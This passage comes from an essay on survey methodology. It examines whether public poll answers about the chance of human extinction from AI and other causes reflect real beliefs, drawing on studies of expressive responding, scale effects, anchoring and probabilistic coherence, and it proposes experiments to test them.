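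Democrats and Republicans, for example, often classify opinions they agree with as facts. They do this less if they can first say whether they agree with the opinions. Bullock and Lenz also describe an experiment by Huber and Yair on judgments of physical attractiveness, in which partisan differences shrank when people first had a chance to send a partisan message.

Across 12 studies, however, the average effect is only about 2% of the scale, and just one of the five articles reporting them shows consistent evidence of expressive responding. The effect seems to depend on what people are allowed to express. When people are classifying opinions, letting them say "I agree" first helps more than letting them say "that is accurate", and for factual statements the reverse is true. Letting people vent in general does not seem to be enough, so researchers have to guess which grievance people want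 to express.

Other things could also explain a change in the answers. The extra question may remind people of things they would not otherwise have considered. It may also clarify the next question, because someone who has just rated the food can see that "service" is not meant to include it.

### When a question measures who people are

Kahan, in *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, argues that some questions about people's beliefs measure their identity. His main example is a true-or-false item stating that human beings developed from earlier species of animals. He compared people's answers with their scores on an 18-item test of scientific knowledge and reasoning. Among people with average scores, about 80% of the less religious and 30% of the more religious answered "true". Within the more religious group, people with higher scores were no more likely to answer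 "true". Kahan estimates that only about 23% of those who outscored 99% of people would do so.

The difference disappeared when the statement began "According to the theory of evolution". Religious people knew what the theory said about as well as others with the same score. Kahan concludes that the original item mostly shows whether religion is part of someone's identity. He makes a similar argument about climate change in a post for his Cultural Cognition Project, where he writes that polls on climate science measure "who they are, whose side they are on".

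A devout respondent may know exactly what biologists think and sincerely reject it, so this is not quite a case of people saying things they don't believe. The reworded item tests his knowledge of their view, whether or not he accepts it.

A pollster could try the same thing with Ruth by asking what most AI researchers think the chance of extinction is. If she said 5% for them and 20% for herself, she would show that she knows roughly what they think. Her own 20% could still be sincere, since she might think that people who build AI for a living play down the danger. Kahan's argument also depends on rival groups having become attached to opposing answers, and Politico's poll suggests that this has hardly happened along party lines on AI.

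### What carries over to extinction

Much of this method cannot be applied to extinction. Nobody can pay Ruth for a correct answer, although researchers could score her answer against those of other respondents. There is also no equivalent of the inauguration photographs, which worked because no honest person could give the wrong answer. Serious people have defended probabilities of AI extinction from 2% to over 90%. The nearest equivalent is probably the zombie apocalypse on YouGov's list, but the people who chose it may have been joking rather than making a point. A list experiment does not require a known correct answer, but it could only estimate how many people believe a statement such as "AI will probably wipe out humanity", and list experiments have a poor record on partisan beliefs.

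The evidence from related topics is mixed. Inflation forecasts, like extinction estimates, are numbers about the future, and in recent experiments incentives for accuracy cut the partisan gap in these forecasts by about 70%. COVID-19, a deadly threat that became a political fight, is among the topics with the weakest evidence of expressive responding. This difference is hard to interpret because researchers have tended to use different methods on different topics.

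In Bullock and colleagues' model, the less certain people are of the right answer, the less accuracy they give up by choosing one that expresses their feelings. A respondent with no idea whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 20% gives up very little by choosing the more satisfying number. For most people, the satisfaction probably comes from showing that they are worried or that they don't trust the companies, and has little to do with party.

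Democrats and Republicans exaggerate in opposite directions, so their exaggerations partly cancel out in the national average. In polls about extinction from AI, worried and distrustful people would all push the average up, and there are far fewer enthusiasts to push it down. Suppose 100 people all think the chance of extinction is 5%. If ten of them say 80% to make a point, the mean rises to 12.5% while the median stays at 5%. So even if few people exaggerate, they could distort the average that newspapers quote.

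The unasked-question design is the most promising of the methods for extinction. Researchers would first need to know who distrusts AI companies and who is worried about AI. They should find this out a few weeks earlier, among questions on other subjects, because asking just beforehand is the treatment. They could then divide people at random into four groups:

- The first group estimates the chance of extinction straight away.
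- The second first says how far it trusts the leaders of AI companies.
- The third first says how worried it is about AI.
- The fourth first answers a neutral question about AI, such as which chatbots it has heard of.

If distrustful people are using the number to complain, they should give lower estimates in the second group than in the fourth, while trusting people's estimates should hardly differ. Lower estimates among worried people in the third group would suggest that such people otherwise use the number to express worry. If the extra questions mainly remind people of reasons to be afraid, estimates should rise instead. Like payment, the design would not detect someone who sincerely infers a high number from her dread.

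A fall in estimates could still mean only that the extra question clarified the extinction question. To help check this, a fifth group could skip the extra question and be told to set aside their opinion of the companies when answering the extinction question. If their estimates fell just as far, clarification would be a plausible explanation.

No one appears to have published an experiment like this on extinction. One obstacle is that it would need a large sample. If the effect were two percentage points, in line with the partisan studies, and the answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need roughly 2,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Each group would then be slightly larger than Rethink Priorities' entire June 2023 sample. Pollsters who already ask about both trust and extinction could run a simpler version at almost no cost by randomising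 which question comes first and publishing the answers for each order separately.

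## Does the answer survive a change in how it is asked?

If people's answers express beliefs, they should be roughly the same in percentages as in odds, because 5% and "1 in 20" are the same number. In the best-known test of this, the typical answer was several hundred thousand times lower when people answered in odds.

### From 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated long-run risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert at 6%.

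The institute also gave some of the questions to 912 college graduates, mostly from the US and Britain. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures. Karger, the institute's research director, recalled wondering whether it had learned anything by asking the specialists, in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

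The institute then asked the same people again in a different way. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to give each risk as a "1-in-X" chance. The median answer was now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

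The first median fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The second fell from 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability). A chance of 1 in 15 million amounts to about 530.

The medians don't show how much each person's answer changed. In an extreme case, where 51 of 101 people say 5% and the other 50 say 1 in 15 million, the median falls by a factor of 750,000 if one person switches to the lower answer. Karger says the public changed their answers a lot, so the real shift probably involved many more people. But everyone answered in percentages first, and some may have taken being asked again, with a list of rare events, as a hint that their first answers were too high.

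### Why the number fell

The obvious possible explanation is anchoring, which is people's tendency to give estimates close to a number they have just seen, even when it is irrelevant. In a demonstration that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 for those who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65. Respondents who have just read about lightning deaths and future presidents might likewise give a very small probability.

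The institute found some evidence of this. When it later removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability still on it. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these people may have a poor grasp of small probabilities, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low.

But an example can also correct a mistake. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, and he put the right answer at around 1 in 50,000. Karger expects examples to improve people's estimates of rare events, because people get little practice with such small probabilities in daily life. But he stressed that the institute didn't yet know whether they do.

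The percentage question may have had anchors of its own. Participants in the tournament received background information that included earlier expert estimates where these existed. If the college graduates saw these estimates too, their answers' resemblance to the experts' is less surprising. Even if they didn't, 5 looks small on a scale that runs to 100.

The percentage scale could also account for some of the fall. As a percentage, 1 in 15 million is about 0.0000067%, which few people would think of typing. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may work better than percentages for probabilities below 1%, because percentages then need decimals. But the same college graduates, also answering in percentages, gave a median of 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, for extinction from AI by 2030. So the scale did not prevent very small answers, though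 it may have discouraged them.

Asking for "1 in X" causes different problems. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* warns that readers sometimes think a 1 in 700 chance is greater than a 1 in 500 chance because 700 is the bigger number. A respondent could make the same mistake and write a large X to express a large danger. Someone who thinks extinction is impossible cannot answer zero and must write an enormous number instead. Whole numbers also cannot express a chance between 50% and 100%, so someone who thinks the chance is 90% would have to write "1 in 1.1".

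Most respondents may never have changed their minds. Suppose a woman thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely. She knows percentages from elections and weather forecasts, where 5% is low, and odds from lotteries, where a low chance is one in several million. She may be expressing the same belief with whatever number counts as "very unlikely" on each scale. One reader of the institute's announcement remarked that 0.1% sounds like a low estimate of extinction and one in a thousand like a high one, though they are equal.

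Karger's example of this is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. As he paraphrased it, she told a *New York Times* podcast that she had to be an optimist about extinction from AI, and when the interviewer asked whether she meant zero, she said it was maybe 15%, which she apparently found reassuring.

This result counts against the attitude reading. People who wanted to sound the alarm could have done so just as easily on the new scale by writing "1 in 10", but the typical respondent chose a probability lower than a random baby's chance of becoming president. People trying to frighten a government into acting wouldn't answer that way. A minority may still have been trying to do this, since we can infer little about the highest answers from a median. The survey also took place in 2022, before AI was as prominent in the news.

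### Separating the scale from the examples

The Forecasting Research Institute changed the scale and added the examples of rare events at the same time, so its results can't show which mattered more. One reader discussing the institute's announcement expected the examples to have the larger effect. Another thought the low answers would persist even with very few examples, because people associate odds with long shots.

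They proposed separating the two. One group would answer in percentages after seeing the same rare events written as percentages (50% for the coin, 0.0003% for lightning and 0.00001% for the president). Another would answer "1 in X" after seeing only familiar events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6), two people in a room of ten sharing a birthday (1 in 9) and dying in a car accident (1 in 100). With two more groups, the design covers every combination:

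| Scale and examples | If only the examples matter | If only the scale matters |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage, rare events | Very low answers | Higher answers |
| Percentage, familiar events | Higher answers | Higher answers |
| "1 in X", rare events | Very low answers | Very low answers |
| "1 in X", familiar events | Higher answers | Very low answers |

If both matter, answers should be lowest with "1 in X" and rare events, and highest with percentages and familiar events. Researchers should assign people to the groups at random and ask each person only once, so that nobody treats a second request as a correction.

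Even this experiment wouldn't show whether the examples change what people think or only how they put it into numbers. To help distinguish these, researchers could ask a question that doesn't require a number, such as whether human extinction by 2100 is more or less likely than a fair coin landing heads ten times in a row (about 1 in 1,000). Someone who really thinks the chance of extinction is 5% should choose extinction, while someone who thinks it is 1 in 15 million should choose the coin. Researchers could then vary the number of tosses to find where each person switches.

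No one appears to have published the crossed experiment for extinction. As of Karger's September 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the "1 in X" question with its examples on superforecasters or experts. It had begun a larger study, led by Pavel Atanasov, of how to ask about low probabilities, using some events with known frequencies. Early answers from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate estimates, but Karger didn't know whether that would hold up.

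An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected specialists to shift less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but specialists' estimates could change much less than the public's and still change a great deal. For example, a thousandfold drop would lower the AI experts' median for extinction from AI from 3% to about 1 in 33,000.

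### Words and percentages

Rethink Priorities published its June 2023 median of 15% alongside the 66% of adults who had chosen "not at all likely" in April. The 66% figure covers only ten years and the 15% figure about 77, so comparing them requires adjusting for the difference in time span.

If the risk is the same every year, a 15% chance over 77 years is equivalent to about 10% over 50 years and 2% over ten. In April, 46% chose "not at all likely" for the next 50 years, so the median respondent was just inside the next category, "only slightly likely", which is a reasonable description of 10%. Over the same period, then, the typical answers in words and in percentages are fairly close.

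The answers at the low end fit less well. In April, 46% of adults chose "not at all likely", but only 13% would answer exactly zero in June. The extra 27 years may explain part of the gap. But many people probably say "not at all likely" about something they would give a few per cent chance, much as Khan offered 15% as an optimist's number. Reporting that 46% of adults see no risk would overstate how many do.

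The two surveys used separate samples, and their questionnaires differed in other ways. The June poll was about a public statement, signed by prominent people in AI, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who read that before giving a percentage had just learned that experts took the danger seriously. A rise in worry can't explain much of the difference, though, because worry barely changed. Rethink Priorities estimated that a randomly chosen adult in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen adult in April, where 50% would mean no difference.

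### Fixing the date or fixing the probability

Researchers can also ask when something will reach a given probability instead of how probable it is by a given date. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) did this in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, which surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They asked when there would be an AI system with subjective experience, meaning one that can perceive and feel things from its own point of view. Most people have little practice with this question and can't check their answers, as with extinction.

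Each respondent answered one of two versions of the question. Adults who estimated probabilities for fixed dates gave medians of 5% for the present, 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100. Adults who named a year for fixed probabilities gave median years of 2030 for 10%, 2050 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The last column below gives a rough comparison, based on linear interpolation between the fixed-date medians.

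| Year | Probability when people named the year | Probability when people were given the date |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | About 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | About 37% |
| 2075 | 90% | About 49% |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference in the median forecast between the two versions. This doesn't prove that the versions are equivalent, but the answers to them differ by a factor of two at most, compared with a factor of more than half a million between the medians in the extinction survey. One likely reason for the smaller gap is that most of these probabilities lie in the middle of the scale, where people have more practice and there is no room for an error of several hundred thousandfold.

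The versions disagree most at high probabilities, probably in large part because people asked for a year couldn't answer "never". When asked separately, the median adult gave a 25% chance that AI systems would never have subjective experience. Anyone who believes that can't consistently name a year by which the probability reaches 90%. But respondents had to name one, and their median answer was 2075. There was a similar but smaller gap among AI researchers, who put the chance at 70% by 2100 in one version and named 2100 as the year for 90% in the other. The same problem could affect extinction surveys, because people who have to give an answer will give one whether or not it fits what they think.

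### Whether the order survives

A person who answers 5% and later 1 in 15 million can't have been reporting the same precise number both times. A vague estimate doesn't explain the difference either, because even Ruth's range, from about 5% to 30%, is far above 1 in 15 million. At least in the 2022 survey, typical respondents who gave a percentage were not reporting how big they already thought the risk was.

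Respondents may still have had beliefs about which dangers are more likely. Someone can be sure that a car accident is more likely to kill them than a lightning strike without having a number for either. If people ranked extinction risks in the same order when the scale changed, the nonattitude reading would be hard to defend, because people who made up their answers from the scale would have no reason to keep the same order.

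The published results provide little evidence about this. The median for extinction from any cause was 2.5 times the median for extinction from AI on the percentage scale, and twice as high on the odds scale. But extinction from AI is one kind of extinction, so anyone who notices this will put the two in that order, even with no opinion about AI.

Nuclear war and AI make a better comparison, because neither includes the other. In the April 2023 survey, adults chose nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction about ten times as often as AI. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 70% thought it at least somewhat likely that nuclear war would end the human race, compared with 44% for AI. The college graduates also gave nuclear war a higher median probability for the period up to 2030, at 1% compared with 0.001% for AI. But their medians for the two causes were equal for 2050, at 1%, and for 2100, at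 2%.

So the order never reverses, but there are sometimes ties. The ties may be genuine, since people could expect AI to become as dangerous as nuclear weapons. They may also come from rounding, because someone who thinks nuclear war is somewhat more dangerous than AI, and that both are very unlikely, could easily write 2% for each. These surveys also covered different people and periods, so we can't tell from them whether the same person would keep the same order on a different scale.

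The institute's data could show more, because the same people answered on both scales, but no one seems to have published the correlation between their two sets of answers. If the people who gave the highest percentages also gave the highest odds, the differences between respondents would be meaningful even though the numbers themselves are not.

A high correlation could still come from a general habit of giving large or small numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the tournament's forecasters who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons. They may have sincerely believed that the world is fragile, or they may just have tended to give larger numbers. Comparing how each person ranks several risks on the two scales would therefore be more informative, because a general habit of giving large numbers would raise all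 the estimates without changing their order.

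## Do the answers obey the rules of probability?

Nobody can check one estimate of extinction risk against the facts, but researchers can check a person's estimates against each other. The rules of probability exclude some combinations of answers whatever the future holds. If P stands for the probability a person states, four rules apply to extinction:

- P(extinction within 50 years) ≤ P(extinction within 100 years)
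- P(extinction from AI) ≤ P(extinction from any cause)
- P(extinction) ≤ P(catastrophe), where a catastrophe kills a large part of humanity or all of it
- P(extinction from AI) + P(extinction from nuclear war) + … ≤ P(extinction from any cause), as long as no extinction counts under two causes

The first three rules hold because a part is never more likely than the whole that contains it. They allow equal answers, though these can have odd implications. For example, answering 5% for both catastrophe and extinction is coherent, but it implies that any catastrophe would kill everyone.

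Specialists' typical answers comfortably satisfy the third rule. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament gave about 9% for a catastrophe by 2100 and 1% for extinction, which implies that about one catastrophe in nine would cause extinction. The experts gave 20% and 6%, which implies nearly one in three.

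### How risk builds up over time

The first rule says only that the answer must not fall as the period gets longer. How much it should rise depends on how the risk is spread over the years. The simplest assumption is that the chance of extinction, *h*, is the same every year. To last *n* years, humanity has to survive each of them in turn, which has a probability of (1 − *h*)^*n*. The chance of extinction within *n* years is therefore

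p(*n*) = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

*Apocalypse Now?* (2016), which forecasts humanity's end from the number of people born so far, uses constant risks of 0.02% and 0.2% a year for comparison. Over longer periods they come to:

| Yearly risk | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.2% | 9.5% | 18.1% | 63.2% |

At low risks, doubling the period almost doubles the probability. At higher risks it adds less, because humanity can die out only once. Good Authority used the same formula in reverse to show that a 50% chance of a nuclear attack within a decade means 6.7% a year, not the 5% you get by dividing by ten.

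A respondent doesn't have to assume that the risk is constant over time. She might think that AI will either kill everyone within 50 years or never do so, in which case she should give the same probability for every longer period. Or she might think the most dangerous technologies are still a century away. The constant-risk formula is useful for comparison, but answers break the rules of probability only if they fall as the period gets longer.

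### A respondent who loses whatever happens

Suppose a respondent named Martin gives a 15% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, 20% from nuclear war, 20% from climate change and 30% from all causes together. He passes the second test because no single cause exceeds the total, but the three causes add up to 55%.

Whether Martin fails the fourth test depends on what counts as a cause. If an AI system started a nuclear war that led to extinction, both AI and nuclear war could count as causes, and with enough overlap of this kind his 30% could be right. To test him, a pollster has to make the causes exclusive, for example by counting each extinction only under the event that set it off, so that extinction from a nuclear war started by AI counts only as extinction from AI. If Martin gives the same four numbers after hearing this definition, his answers are incoherent.

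A bookmaker could take advantage of Martin's numbers. Nobody on Earth could settle a bet on extinction, so imagine Martin as a visitor from another planet who bets on ours. The bookmaker sells him three tickets for £15, £20 and £20, each of which pays £100 if humanity dies out from the cause named on it. Martin sells the bookmaker a ticket for £30 that pays £100 if humanity dies out from any cause. Every price is fair by his own numbers, but he has paid £55 and received £30, so he starts £25 down.

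If humanity survives, no ticket pays out and he loses £25. If AI, nuclear war or climate change kills everyone, he collects £100 on one ticket and pays £100 on the other, so he still loses £25. If an asteroid kills everyone, he collects nothing and pays £100, so he loses £125.

Martin can make his numbers consistent by raising the total to at least 55% or by lowering the probabilities he gives the three causes. If he shrinks all three in proportion until they add up to 30%, AI falls to about 8%. The bets show that his numbers are inconsistent, but not which ones he should change. If a newspaper printed only his 15% for AI, readers couldn't tell that it conflicts with his other answers.

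People avoid this problem when they divide up a total. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 of the 5 points. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate was one in six, or about 17%, with AI contributing about 10 points. Polls of the public rarely ask for such a breakdown.

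### Fifty, a hundred and five hundred years

*Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a July 2018 survey in which an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, asked Americans on Mechanical Turk how likely humans were to go extinct within 50, 100 and 500 years. The questions came in random order. After typing each answer as a percentage, people rated their confidence in it from 0 ("I have no idea") to 100 ("I am totally sure"). The final sample of 395 people excludes anyone who typed a number above 100.

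| | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Mean | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| Share who answered 0% | 34% | 20% | 7% |
| Share who answered 50% or more | 6% | 13% | 30% |
| Median confidence | 80 | 65 | 57 |

The median answer rose with the length of the period, as the first rule requires. The write-up doesn't include a count of the individuals who broke the rule, and the median could have risen even if quite a few did. But at least 27% must have given a higher number for 500 years than for 50, since 34% answered zero for 50 years and only 7% did so for 500.

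The size of the rise is plausible too. A constant risk that adds up to 5% over 100 years would be 2.5% over 50 years and 23% over 500, fairly close to the median answers of 1% and 20%. One reader of the results noticed that the second half-century looks much more dangerous than the first. The median answers imply a 1% chance of extinction in the first 50 years and, if humanity survives those, about a 4% chance in the next 50. This increase is consistent with the rules of probability, whatever its cause. The reader suspected it was a side effect of how people pick numbers, but wondered whether talk of climate change, which often concerns the next 50 to 100 years, had influenced them.

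The attitude reading doesn't obviously predict this rise. Fear depends partly on how soon a danger might arrive, so if people were only expressing dread as a number, we wouldn't expect that number to grow twentyfold when the period lengthens from 50 years to 500. The fall in confidence also suggests that people noticed the period and took it into account.

Everyone answered all three questions, so a person with no view could have adjusted the later answers to fit the first. Another reader pointed out that, because the order was random, this problem could be avoided by comparing only the first answer each person gave. About 130 people should have started with each period. The reader expected these first answers to differ less than the table suggests, but the write-up doesn't report them.

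Comparing separate samples provides a rougher check. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* also cites several Mechanical Turk studies that Spencer Greenberg ran in 2017, in which the median probability of extinction within 50 years ranged from 0.00001% to 1%. In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, the American median for this century was 5%. So the longer period has the higher median even when nobody saw both questions. The means follow this pattern less clearly, since Greenberg's ranged from 11% to 18% for 50 years and the 2018 mean for 100 years was 16%. A minority who gave very high answers raised these means, and perhaps the period matters less to them. The studies also offered different response options, so the period isn't the only difference in either comparison.

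Among the college graduates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median probability of extinction from AI rose two-thousandfold when the deadline moved from 2030 to 2100, while the median for nuclear war only doubled. That makes sense if people think of nuclear weapons as an existing danger and AI as one that is still developing. It would be strange if people were expressing only how much they disliked each thing.

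### When the part is bigger than the whole

The published medians break the second rule. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports a median of 5% for extinction from any cause this century, but Rethink Priorities' median for extinction from AI alone by 2100 was 15%.

Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. The Rethink Priorities respondents had also just heard about warnings on AI from prominent people. But the college graduates, who answered both questions, gave AI the lower median. Perhaps people follow the rule when they are asked about both the part and the whole, but when asked about only one, they judge it without considering the other.

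YouGov's 2023 figures show a similar pattern in answers given in words rather than numbers. Seventy percent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that nuclear war would end the human race, while 51% thought the same of extinction from any cause within the next millennium. The gap would just close if everyone who was unsure about the millennium had answered that extinction was likely. Some people may also have taken the nuclear war question to be about what such a war would do if it happened.

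The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a general account of such cases in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is the support for A divided by the support for both:

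P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Spelling out what a description includes ("unpacking" it) usually adds support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes them more vivid. Suppose for Martin the phrase "human extinction" has 6 units of support and "no extinction" has 14, so he gives extinction a probability of 6/20, or 30%. If the pollster instead asks about "extinction from AI, nuclear war, climate change or anything else", the support might rise to 12 units, and he would give the same event a probability of 12/26, or 46%, without having learned anything new about the world.

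A question about extinction from AI alone mentions one danger vividly and leaves every alternative vague, so people should give a high probability. The same goes for a question about nuclear war alone. If people are asked about each cause separately, their answers should therefore add up to more than the probability they give for extinction from any cause.

People may instead take the question as a hint, as Ruth did when she reasoned that the pollster wouldn't have asked about something absurd. Tversky and Koehler tested this explanation by having people take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. The digit was random, so it gave no hint, but the percentages for the different digits still added up to more than 100.

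### Doctors make the same mistake

Such incoherence would be strong evidence against real beliefs if it appeared only on remote questions like extinction. But Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found it among doctors who were judging patients. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, and the average answers were:

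- 14% that he would die during this hospital stay
- 26% that he would leave hospital but die within a year
- 55% that he would live for between one and ten years
- 69% that he would live for more than ten years

Exactly one of these must happen, so the estimates should add up to 100%. They added up to 164%. With only two possibilities the problem disappeared. One group of medical students gave the man a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay, and another gave him a 21% chance of dying during it, for a total of 99%. (Two-way splits are not always this tidy, as Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found some that exceeded 100% and some that fell short.)

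Listing more possibilities also changed people's decisions. The researchers gave medical students the case of a woman with a fever and a headache, and told them that many diagnoses were possible. When the researchers named only sinusitis as an example, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when they added four more serious conditions. The students weren't giving numbers, so they couldn't have been using them to express a feeling. The wording seems to have changed their judgment of the case itself.

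So a person can act on her beliefs and still give probabilities that don't add up. Martin's 55% is no worse than the probabilities heart specialists might give for their own patients.

### Starting from equal shares

The number of options on a list can itself affect people's answers. Fox and Clemen showed in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* that people's estimates lean towards giving every listed possibility the same probability. They suggest that people start with equal probabilities, an "ignorance prior", and then adjust too little for what they know. The probability people give an event therefore depends on how the question divides up the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence.

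Small changes of wording can change the probabilities people give. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, so people may start from one in two, while "Which day will be hottest?" suggests seven, so they may start from one in seven for Sunday. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* repeated the experiments behind this example and mostly confirmed their results, though the effects were weaker and two parts did not clearly replicate.

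The effect could be large for extinction. Suppose a woman's evidence points to a 2% chance of extinction from AI, but she moves only three quarters of the way from her starting point to that figure. If the question is yes-or-no, she starts at 50% and ends at 14%. If it lists five causes, "another cause" and "no extinction", she starts at one in seven and ends at about 5%. The three quarters is invented, so the 14% doesn't explain Rethink Priorities' 15%. But the example shows how an honest person with a steady opinion could report very different numbers depending on the format of the question.

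Adding more causes to the question would also test the nonattitude reading. Someone with no opinion has no basis for moving away from an equal split among the options, so her answer should stay near the equal share and fall roughly in line with it as the list grows. The known medians are far below 50%, so most respondents cannot simply be defaulting to one in two. They have some view, even if it is only a sense that the world probably won't end.

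### What noise can do by itself

Some incoherence needs no special psychology. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, imagine a person who reasons correctly but has an unreliable memory. To judge the chance of rain, she recalls a number of days and counts the rainy ones, but misreads each day with a probability *d*. If the true share of rainy days is *P*, her average estimate is the rainy days she reads correctly plus the dry days she reads wrongly:

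*P*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *P*)*d* = *P* + *d* − 2*dP*

With *d* at 5%, a true share of 2% becomes an average estimate of 6.8%, while 50% stays at 50%. The errors don't cancel out at 2% because there are far more dry days to mistake for rainy ones than rainy days to mistake for dry ones.

If a whole consists of *n* exclusive parts, her estimates for the parts will exceed her estimate for the whole by (*n* − 1)*d* on average. For example, if five exclusive causes have a combined true probability of 5%, then with the same *d* she would put the total at 9.5% on average, but her five separate estimates would add up to 29.5%. She would look badly incoherent even though she had made no error of logic.

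Costello and Watts tested the model on Irish weather, which their participants presumably knew well. In the first experiment, 83 people judged the chance that a random day would be, for example, cloudy, cold, "cloudy and cold", and "cloudy or cold". They gave the "and" combination a higher probability than one of its parts in 49% of cases, and the "or" combination a lower probability than one of its parts in 51%. A respondent makes the second error if she thinks extinction from AI is more likely than extinction from any cause. In the second experiment, with 66 students, the rates were 46% and 40%.

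But the errors followed a pattern. For any two events, the rules of probability require that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

and in the model the noise in the four estimates cancels out. In the first experiment this sum averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale, very close to zero, even though about half the individual comparisons broke a rule. In the second, it averaged −3.9, and a similar expression averaged 3.8. People whose answers seemed noisier also broke the rules more often.

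Random errors alone will make a person's answers break a rule more often when the two probabilities are closer together. When the probabilities are equal, this should happen about half the time. Suppose a person thinks the chance of extinction is 2% from AI and 5% from any cause, and each answer has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, she will give AI a higher probability than the total about a third of the time. If the two probabilities were 30 points apart, she would almost never do so. People will therefore make more of these mistakes about extinction than about many everyday events, just because the probabilities are small and close together.

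Noise can't fully explain why the physicians' four estimates added up to 164%. In the model, an average estimate never falls below *d*. The physicians' lowest average was 14%, so their *d* could hardly have been more than about 14%, and their estimates should have added up to at most 128%. Even the low end of the actual total's margin of error was 134%. Something else, probably unpacking, must have added to the total. Crupi and Tentori (2016) also dispute the claim that noise explains the best-known biases.

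The model doesn't fit extinction well in any case, because nobody has memories of past extinctions to count. Costello and Watts allow for noise from other sources, but in *Probability Theory Plus Noise* (2018) they argue that noise moves estimates towards the middle of the scale when people judge how often something happens, and away from it when people draw inferences from evidence. Judging the probability of extinction seems more like inference, so it isn't clear that noise would raise people's estimates.

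### Comparing extinction with ordinary events

A useful test would compare how coherent people are about extinction with how coherent they are about similar events on which they clearly have beliefs. Researchers could ask the same people about extinction and about, say, a severe flood in their own town. They could ask about floods within 5, 10 and 50 years, in proportion to 50, 100 and 500 years for extinction. They could also ask about floods from a burst dam, from heavy rain and from any cause, to match the questions about extinction from AI and from any cause. The flood probabilities should be about as low and as close together as the extinction probabilities, because otherwise noise alone would produce a difference in coherence.

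If people broke the rules equally often on both topics, their incoherence would be no reason to deny that they have beliefs about extinction. If they did much worse on extinction, scattered errors would point to the nonattitude reading. But if the errors came mainly from people who distrust AI companies and gave AI too high a probability, they would point to the attitude reading.

Another sign of an attitude would be giving the same number for every time period. Researchers would have to set aside people who always answer zero, since they may just be rounding down a tiny risk. They should also ask the rest why their number doesn't change, because it is coherent to think that we'll either destroy ourselves soon or not at all. Someone who gives 40% for 50, 100 and 500 years, and can't give a reason like that, is more likely to be expressing how bad things feel.

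But obeying the rules wouldn't prove that someone believes her numbers. If she multiplied all her real estimates by five to sound the alarm, and none of them went above 100%, she would still give each specific risk a lower probability than the broader risk that includes it. Phillips and Pohl cite a survey in which Londoners put the chance of a terror attack on Britain at 66% and of a direct threat to themselves or their families at 34%. The order is sensible, but 34% looks very high for one household. For comparison, even in 2001 a New Yorker's chance of being killed by terrorism was under 0.04%.

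People who give a high estimate for one danger may also give high estimates for others. If people use the number mainly to express worry, anxious people should give high figures for AI, pandemics, asteroids and every other danger, whatever they know about each. Rethink Priorities has suggested having the same people rate every risk, which would show how strongly the estimates are correlated. As with the tournament's forecasters, though, a high correlation could reflect a sincere view, because some people do expect the world to end. UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that nearly a third of a national sample of 1,409 Americans said the world would end within their lifetime, and that this expectation was strongly linked to how they saw global risks.

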